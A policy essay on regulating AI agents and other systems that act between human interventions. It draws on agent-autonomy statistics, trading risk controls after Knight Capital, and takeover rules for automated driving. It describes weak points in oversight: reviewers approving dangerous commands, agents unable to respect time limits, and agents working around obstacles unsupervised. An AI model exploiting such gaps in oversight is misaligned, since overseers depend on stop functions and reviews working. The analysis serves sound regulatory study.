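# Regulating AI systems that operate continuously between human interventions

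## Autonomy, persistence, speed and the time between interventions

Some AI systems act for minutes, days or years without a person reviewing each step. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, an automated insulin pump adjusts doses while its wearer sleeps, and software agents write code or answer messages after their users have gone home. Legislators cannot count on a person being present at each act, but they can tie limits to measurable features: how freely the system chooses its actions, how long it runs and how fast it acts.

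Much of the current debate concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A *human intervention* is a point at which a person can approve, change or stop what the system does, with enough information and time to do so. Someone who clicks "approve" on a command they have not read has not intervened in this sense, nor has a driver who gets a warning half a second before a collision. The *intervention interval* is the time, or the number of actions, between one human intervention and the next.

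### Three features that vary independently

*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Persistence* is a system's ability to keep operating, or to resume by itself, over time, across sessions and while its user is absent. *Speed* is the number of actions a system takes in a given time, relative to the number a person can review in that time. Ten actions a minute may be too fast for a supervisor to review, even if that is slow for a computer.

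A system can have a lot of one feature and little of the others. A thermostat runs for years without attention, but it acts a few times an hour and can only switch the heating on or off. A trading program may send thousands of orders a second but only trade the instruments on its list. A coding agent that waits for approval before every command might be able to do almost anything on its user's computer, but it has little autonomy and stops when the user closes the window.

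The thermostat also shows that the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. It switches without anyone's approval, but it has only two actions to choose between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. For legal purposes, the useful part of agency is the *action space*, the set of actions that a system can and may take, because an inspector can check a list of tools and permissions but not an intention.

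Persistent software can start work by itself as well as keep running until someone switches it off. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) began an overnight session when the system detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. It had no task from the user and chose its work from built-in patrol and self-improvement routines. A policy limited it to inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible local maintenance, and ruled out payments, outside publication and destructive changes to the system. Such a policy counts as a *pre-set limit*, meaning a bound that software or hardware enforces without a human decision at the time, if the operating system withholds the relevant permissions, but not if the policy is only written in the agent's instructions.

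The same caution applies to limits on running time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on 222 tasks. Some experiments added a single instruction on how long to work, from about a minute to several days. The paper concludes that an agent may be able to complete a task and still be unable to control how much time it spends. A legal cap on running time therefore needs a timer outside the agent.

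### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control places a person in, on or out of a loop of decision and action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). With a human *in the loop*, the system suggests an action and proceeds only if the person approves. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless the person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, it acts without any human involvement.

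The difference matters most when nobody responds, because a system with a person in the loop then waits, while one with a person on the loop proceeds. A rule that allows the on-the-loop arrangement has to specify a *fallback state*, the condition the system must enter when it fails or no human responds, such as a vehicle being stopped at the roadside.

People in these positions are prone to two well-known weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor a process. It makes them slow or clumsy when they have to take over, as experiments with drivers confirm.

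Feng and colleagues divide the ground more finely, by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does by itself | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but carries out none without approval | Runs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works on its own share of the tasks | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
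| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works over long periods, asking for preferences and expertise | Can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Everything except obstacles it cannot resolve and actions that need sign-off | Approves, rejects, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Everything, including finding ways around obstacles | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

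They mainly argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer can build the same model and tools to run at any of the five levels, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each step. If that is right, a regulator can demand a lower level of autonomy without demanding a weaker model. They also suggest assigning the level by running the agent with no user, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a set success rate. The level would depend on how much help the agent needed.

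Feng's scale has two problems for legal use. It contains no unit of time, so an agent that needs approval every minute and one that needs it every month are both at level 4. Other scales also use the same numbers with different meanings, so a statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale would be close to meaningless. On the scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that Lassiter and Bent describe, a level 3 system performs most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, level 3 is the AI as a collaborator, a role that Feng's scale gives to the user at level 2.

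### Two formulas and a worked example

Simple arithmetic supplies the missing unit. For a system that acts at a steady rate:

unreviewed actions = action rate × intervention interval

If something goes wrong and each further action does harm:

loss before a stop = action rate × loss per action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

For example, an agent that performs 10 actions a minute for 8 hours performs 4,800 actions. Reviewing each for 30 seconds takes 40 hours, so one agent working one shift occupies five full-time reviewers. The number of reviewers needed per agent is the action rate multiplied by the review time, so it doesn't depend on the length of the shift. The assumed rate is plausible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example run with 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, or about four and a half a minute, which would keep two reviewers busy at 30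 seconds an action.

Suppose the illustrative agent develops a fault and each action costs $5. If people need 30 minutes to notice the fault, 10 to decide what to do and 2 to halt the agent, the loss is $2,100. An instant *stop function*, meaning a way for a person or another system to halt operation, would save $100 of that. An alarm that cut detection to 3 minutes would save $1,350. The stop function deserves far more attention when the system is faster, because a program that sends 1,000 orders a second would send another 120,000 during a two-minute halt.

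A regulator can reduce these totals by shortening the interval, slowing the system or limiting what each action can do. Shorter intervals require more labour and tire the reviewer. Slowing the illustrative agent to two actions a minute would let one person keep up, but it would cut the agent's output by four fifths, which removes much of the reason for using it. Limits on each action, such as a spending cap or a ban on deletions, reduce the loss without adding reviewers, but someone has to know beforehand which actions are dangerous.

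That knowledge could save a lot of review time, because few actions are consequential. Of the 98 actions in the example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Reviewing just those two would have taken a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the illustrative agent would take about 38 such actions a shift, which would require 19 minutes of review. The difficulty is identifying these actions. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls after the event, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may be unable to tell reliably which of its actions are consequential.

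The loss formula is also limited because it assumes that every action does the same harm. One misdirected message can do all the damage at once, and then the time to halt hardly matters. A raw count of steps also doesn't measure how ambitious a task is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a cap on unreviewed actions would partly be a cap on errors.

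*Minimal Oversight* (2026) models the quality of a system's output as drifting downwards with random fluctuations, and defines "autonomy time" as the expected time before quality falls below a chosen floor. With constant drift, that time equals the starting margin above the floor divided by the rate of decline. A system that starts ten points above the floor and loses one point an hour has an autonomy time of ten hours. But this is an average, and in such a model more than half of runs cross the floor earlier, so a cautious regulator would set the interval between interventions well below it. The method suits gradual decline, such as a model whose data slowly go out of date, but offers little protection against sudden errors, such as a misdirected message.

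### How long agents work alone at present

The Anthropic study, published in February, measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The end of a turn also doesn't prove that anyone checked the result.

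The interval is longer than the 45 seconds might suggest when it is counted in actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found that each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as novice averaged about five actions per prompt, while expert sessions averaged about 12. These figures exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and where the longest unsupervised runs are likely to occur.

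Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring, and argues that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons only partly support Anthropic's interpretation, because they show that users were paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well.

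The evidence against step-by-step approval is stronger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor slip one clearly dangerous command into a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with automation bias, and it suggests that more frequent interventions can make each one less effective.

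Product defaults have since moved away from individual approvals. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that only about 7% of chats in its comparable mode interrupt the user at all.

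OpenAI's figures add up the hours of agents that run side by side, so they need more careful reading. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had the company's Codex agent running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, not a single 71-hour run. In the formulas, three parallel agents triple the action rate while the supervisor's time stays the same. Outside OpenAI the totals were much lower, and roughly two thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week studied.

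Much longer single runs exist, mostly as demonstrations. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the agent built a design tool over about 25 uninterrupted hours. Anthropic says that Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which does not rule out some human involvement.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, publishes a *time horizon* for each model it tests. In public debate, people most often mistake this number for an agent's running time, but it is based on how long tasks take humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks in a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity work and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on the same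 tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR data cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, when it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of October, Metavert found no horizons for later frontier models in METR's table. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) listed in January take a person eight hours or longer. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops by 40% without the publicly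 available tasks, which would leave about seven hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs or is allowed to run. METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task may take the agent only a few hours. Anthropic's February study already showed a wide gap between METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, though Anthropic cautioned that the two were not directly comparable. OpenAI's finding that more than 70% of users in May 2026 gave Codex a task worth over an hour can be misread in the same way, because the hour is the time a person would need.

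A long unsupervised run also doesn't imply a long time horizon, because the run can consist of easy work. METR counts a thousand consecutive one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that worked through them unattended for a week would have a long intervention interval, but its time horizon would be no longer than before. A regulator can use the time horizon to judge what people might soon delegate, but to limit unsupervised operation, it needs to measure the interval itself, in minutes or actions, from the logs of the system in use.

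## Automated trading: limits checked before each order

Long before AI agents existed, trading firms let software place orders faster than anyone could review them. Regulators therefore mostly require a computer to check each order against limits the firm sets in advance. The failure of one firm's controls in 2012 shows why it matters where that check takes place.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

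Knight Capital Americas, a US broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself), handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The most detailed account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

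Knight's order router, SMARS, took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until they filled the parent. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which from then on would keep sending child orders even after the parent was full.

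In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

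Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent child orders without end. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but it sat in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading, and in one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

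### The loss formula applied to Knight

Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading. In the loss formula, the action rate averaged about 1,500 executions a second and the loss averaged about $115 per execution. The faulty repair probably raised that rate because it spread the defective code to more servers.

Slow detection caused most of the loss for the illustrative agent in the previous section, but Knight's staff noticed the position almost at once. They spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do, so a faster alarm after 9:30 would have saved little. An instruction to disconnect before diagnosing the problem could have saved most of the money, and so could an employee who read the emails in the hour and a half before the market opened.

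The $115 figure is the final loss divided by the number of trades, so nobody could have used it as a limit on the day. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own. The loss came to roughly 7% of the combined value of these positions. It depended on the prices at which Knight could close them, so the same errors would have cost a different amount in a calmer or more hostile market.

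A firm can, however, count its positions as they grow. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The errors added an average of nearly $2.5 million in unwanted positions a second, so a working limit would have tripped in about one second, before anyone could react.

### Rule 15c3-5 in the United States

The law already required Knight to have such a control. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access.

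The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for itself. Its systems must block any order that would take the total over a threshold. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones. The systems stop these orders before they reach the market, even if nobody at the firm is watching.

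Each broker chooses its own thresholds because the rule sets no dollar amounts, and inspectors judge whether those thresholds are reasonable for the broker's business. The same rule can therefore cover a small broker and a bank, but a firm can also choose a threshold so high that it never blocks an order.

A broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a customer cannot raise them. SEC staff allow a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may assign these checks by contract to a client that is itself a broker-dealer, if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

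The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind that certification had never covered whether the router could malfunction. Certification made a senior person answerable, but it did not ensure that the reviews covered the relevant risks.

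Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, its order router, but had no adequate check on the orders leaving it, such as comparing them with the orders that went in. The SEC concluded that the firm needed controls immediately before orders reach the market. The same reasoning applies to any system that breaks an approved instruction into many smaller actions, because a check on the instruction doesn't limit the actions.

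Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of the trading loss, so the penalty can have added little to the firm's own reasons to be careful. Trading law benefits because a firm usually bears much of the loss from its own runaway program. Others still suffered, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

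More recent inspections suggest that firms find the rule easier to adopt than to maintain. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, exempted certain order types from price checks or let an exchange set their limits for them. Some also lacked procedures to restore a threshold after temporarily raising it. FINRA does not give the number of firms, so the report does not show how common these failures are.

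### Pre-trade controls and the kill function in the EU

EU law is more specific about the controls. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have effective risk controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) specifies what these firms' systems must count and what they must do when a limit is reached.

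| Control | What the system counts or detects | What it does automatically | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Order price against a set range | Blocks or cancels the order | Set the range |
| Maximum order value and volume | Size of each order | Keeps the order off the market | Set the maximum |
| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations | Prevents excessive messages | Set the limit |
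| Execution throttle | Number of times a strategy has run | Disables the trading system | A designated employee re-enables it |
| Real-time alert | Signs of unexpected trading | Warns staff within five seconds | Respond as soon as possible |
| Kill function | Not a counter | Cancels unexecuted orders once triggered | Decide when to use it |

The execution throttle is a rare example of a legal cap on consecutive automated actions. After a number of repetitions set by the firm, the system stops without any action by staff and stays off until a person turns it back on. Knight's lost counter had done a similar job for a single order.

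The five-second deadline applies only to the alert, not to the human response. At its average rate, Knight's system would have made more than 7,000 executions and built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds. At that speed, an alert is useful only if an automatic block has already stopped the orders.

The kill function cancels only orders that have not yet been executed, so it could not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in a published answer that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset at once. The firm must therefore be able to match every order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it. It must also have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, since an abrupt shutdown can leave large positions unmanaged.

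Before deployment, a firm must restrict what an algorithm can do by setting limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it. A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must pass their orders through its own controls, even if the clients run their own checks.

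A firm may release a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the request and a designated person has authorised it. Many systems also use "soft blocks", which are warnings that a trader can dismiss. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered a basket worth $444 billion and dismissed a list of warnings. According to the penalty notice that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

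Share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply that morning, and national regulators across the EU then jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and weren't always robust. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order after a soft block and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. That leaves evidence of careless approvals, although the review may come too late to stop the order.

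### Message rates as a legal threshold

EU law also uses speed to decide which firms need closer regulation. MiFID II defines high-frequency trading by three features: infrastructure that minimises delay, a system that decides on individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages during the day. Delegated Regulation 2017/565 defines a high rate as an average of at least two messages a second in any single instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second across all instruments on the venue. The count includes only messages sent for the firm's own trading in instruments with a liquid market.

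A firm that meets the definition needs authorisation even if it would otherwise be exempt, and must keep detailed records of its orders. According to ESMA (2017), firms should check at least monthly whether they meet the definition. They can also ask trading venues for an estimate of their average rate, so the regulator doesn't have to rely only on the firm's own count.

The threshold is an average, so it identifies habitually fast firms but can miss a dangerous burst. A program that sent 1,000 messages a second for one minute and then nothing for the rest of an eight-and-a-half-hour session would average just under two a second. The message limits and throttles in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 have to deal with such bursts. If a law on AI agents used action rates, it would likewise need both a long average to decide who it covers and a short window to stop a runaway process.

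### Pauses for a whole market

Controls at individual firms can't prevent a crash caused by a combination of orders that are each acceptable. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, traces much of the fall to one large fund. At 2:32 p.m., the fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

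High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. The 9% rule was a pre-set limit, but it was tied to trading volume, which other programs could inflate.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to read an alert, so the pause probably worked by giving new buy orders time to collect. The pause applied only to the futures, and some individual shares kept falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments before.

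US exchanges have since adopted *limit up-limit down* for individual shares. A share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either side during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause. Market-wide *circuit breakers* stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes in the last 35 minutes of the session. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

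The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), as published by Better Regulation, requires trading venues to limit the orders each member sends per second and to have mechanisms to manage volatility. Venues must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders, so they can stop a faulty firm from trading even if its own staff are still looking for the cause.

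The evidence for circuit breakers comes from the recovery in 2010 and from March 2020, when a 7% fall halted US trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and market participants concluded in 2021 that those halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, some of the group's members run the circuit breakers, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

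The main objection to trading halts is the "magnet effect": traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, and so bring it about. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in a theoretical paper in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), reaches a similar result in a model in which the market becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold. One example is the system China introduced in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market hit the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the pause, and trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it had begun. The authorities suspended the system that evening, in its first week.

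China's thresholds were unusually close together and investors had other reasons to sell, so the episode is better evidence against that design than against pauses in general. The magnet effect also requires traders to know the threshold and try to sell before one another. A broker's limit on its own orders is private, so other traders have no known threshold to sell ahead of.

### Supervisors on AI in trading, 2025 and 2026

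Supervisors have so far mainly applied existing rules to AI. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral and warns of agents that act without human approval, exceed the user's authority or reason in steps that are hard to trace. It asks firms to consider where to place a human in the loop and how to restrict an agent's actions, but proposes no numerical standard for either. Its members still most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them.

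The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Its handbook still contains the UK version of the EU's algorithmic trading standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive analytics, but it dealt with conflicts of interest and would not have changed the market access rule.

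In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA (2026) says firms should consider testing an algorithm again after retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a system keeps learning while it runs, last year's tests may no longer describe its behaviour.

In the briefing, ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic when a trader authorises each order before it goes out, if a computer has determined the price, timing, quantity or another parameter of the order. A firm could challenge this reading in court, because MiFID II refers to "limited or no human intervention". The reading makes sense as policy, because otherwise a firm could escape the controls by hiring someone to approve every order.

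### Why the limits work for orders

An order has a price, a size and a sender, and a computer can compare these with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second, without assessing whether the order is wise or why the program sent it. The harm also accumulates in a unit that the firm already tracks, so the firm can add up the exposure from thousands of orders and stop trading when it reaches a set total. That total has to include orders sent but not yet filled, which Knight's position limits did not count.

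Orders also reach an exchange through a limited number of firms. A customer's program has to trade through a broker or another member, which has a licence, capital and a named person responsible for its controls. Regulators can inspect that firm in advance and fine it afterwards. The order limits don't determine whether a contract made by an algorithm binds its user.

These conditions don't hold for most AI agents. An agent with a browser and a command line can send a message, delete a file or change an account through many different services, and there is no common unit for measuring the harm. Payments are most like trading orders, since they have an amount and pass through a bank or card network. For other actions, a legislator would first have to create such a gateway, for instance by requiring agents to act only through a tool that records and limits their permissions.

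Even in trading, numerical limits miss some kinds of misconduct. A manipulator can place many orders that each pass every price and size check but together create a false impression of demand. Detecting this requires interpreting a pattern, so EU law leaves it to separate surveillance systems, whose alerts may arrive the next trading day.

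## Automated driving: ten seconds to take over, then a safe stop

Unlike a trading system, which can block an order and leave the market as it was, a car on a motorway can't just switch off, because someone or something has to steer and brake until it stops. Vehicle law therefore has to specify how long an automated car waits for a person to take over, what it does in the meantime and where it stops if nobody responds.

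### UN Regulation 157, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further input from the driver. Under its type approval system, a national authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer sells it, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

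A driver can activate the system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, and the system must have passed a self-check. If one of these conditions is no longer met, the system normally must immediately ask the driver to take over.

The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, about the pace of heavy motorway traffic. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), that raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023. A manufacturer may set a higher maximum than 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

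The regulation sets no maximum on how long the system may drive, so the interval between interventions can last a whole motorway journey. But the car must keep checking that the driver could intervene. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate movements of the head or body, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver's seat is empty, it must make the same request after one second.

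The regulation calls this request a *transition demand*. The system also issues one before a known event, such as a motorway exit, and as soon as it detects an unexpected event, such as roadworks, or detects a failure that affects its performance. The demand consists of a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screen stop immediately. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop the car just because it is waiting.

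If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, an automatic stop intended to minimise danger to occupants and other road users. The manoeuvre must not begin until ten seconds after the demand starts, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. A manufacturer can allow the driver more time. The table shows the distance covered if the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that the regulation normally envisages for the manoeuvre.

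| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the ten-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |

At either speed, the car travels more than twice its minimum detection range before the manoeuvre may begin. It will meet traffic that it could not detect when it asked the driver to take over, and it must handle that traffic without the driver, including by emergency braking. The wait is safe only while the system can still drive competently, so a severe failure cancels the wait.

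Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h just after the last sign of availability. If the system uses the full 30 seconds and the full 15 seconds of warning, waits another ten seconds and then brakes, the whole sequence takes 64 seconds and the car travels 2.1 kilometres before it stops.

The system must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, or stop in its own lane if it can't change lanes. After the manoeuvre it leaves the hazard lights on and switches itself off, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine. The execution throttle in EU trading law also requires a person to turn the system back on.

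A data recorder logs each activation, transition demand, minimum-risk manoeuvre and driver override, with the reason and a time accurate to one second. Investigators can use these records to establish whether the car or the driver was in control and roughly how long the driver had to respond, but not why the software misjudged a situation. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance to a testing body, and the authority can withdraw approval if the manufacturer's cars do not conform. What the driver must do and who pays for a crash depend on national law.

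### How long drivers take

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested how quickly drivers resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 people let the car drive while they either monitored it or read, and took over when prompted. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when they were monitoring, with a range of 2 to 26 seconds, and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, with a range of 3 to 21.

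A legal minimum of six seconds would be too short for about half of drivers. The average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a few take very long. For example, if response times followed a log-normal curve (a standard lopsided distribution) with a median of 6.1 seconds and a spread that roughly fits the observed range, about one driver in six would take more than ten seconds. A legislator needs the time within which, say, 99% of drivers respond, and a sample of 26 is far too small to estimate it.

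Average takeover times also depend on the situations that experimenters set up. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The reported means averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device. Under Regulation 157, the demand to take over escalates within four seconds, so drivers may respond sooner than Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried volunteers.

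Drivers who take over quickly can still drive poorly. In *Take Over!* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave 32 simulator drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle, and those with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after automation ended. A driver can therefore take the wheel within ten seconds and still be unsteady half a minute later. Under Regulation 157, the system checks during a handover that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road, but it does not test how well they then drive.

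Drivers asked to watch throughout can still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested drivers on a track in a car that drove very reliably but needed supervision. The researchers told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

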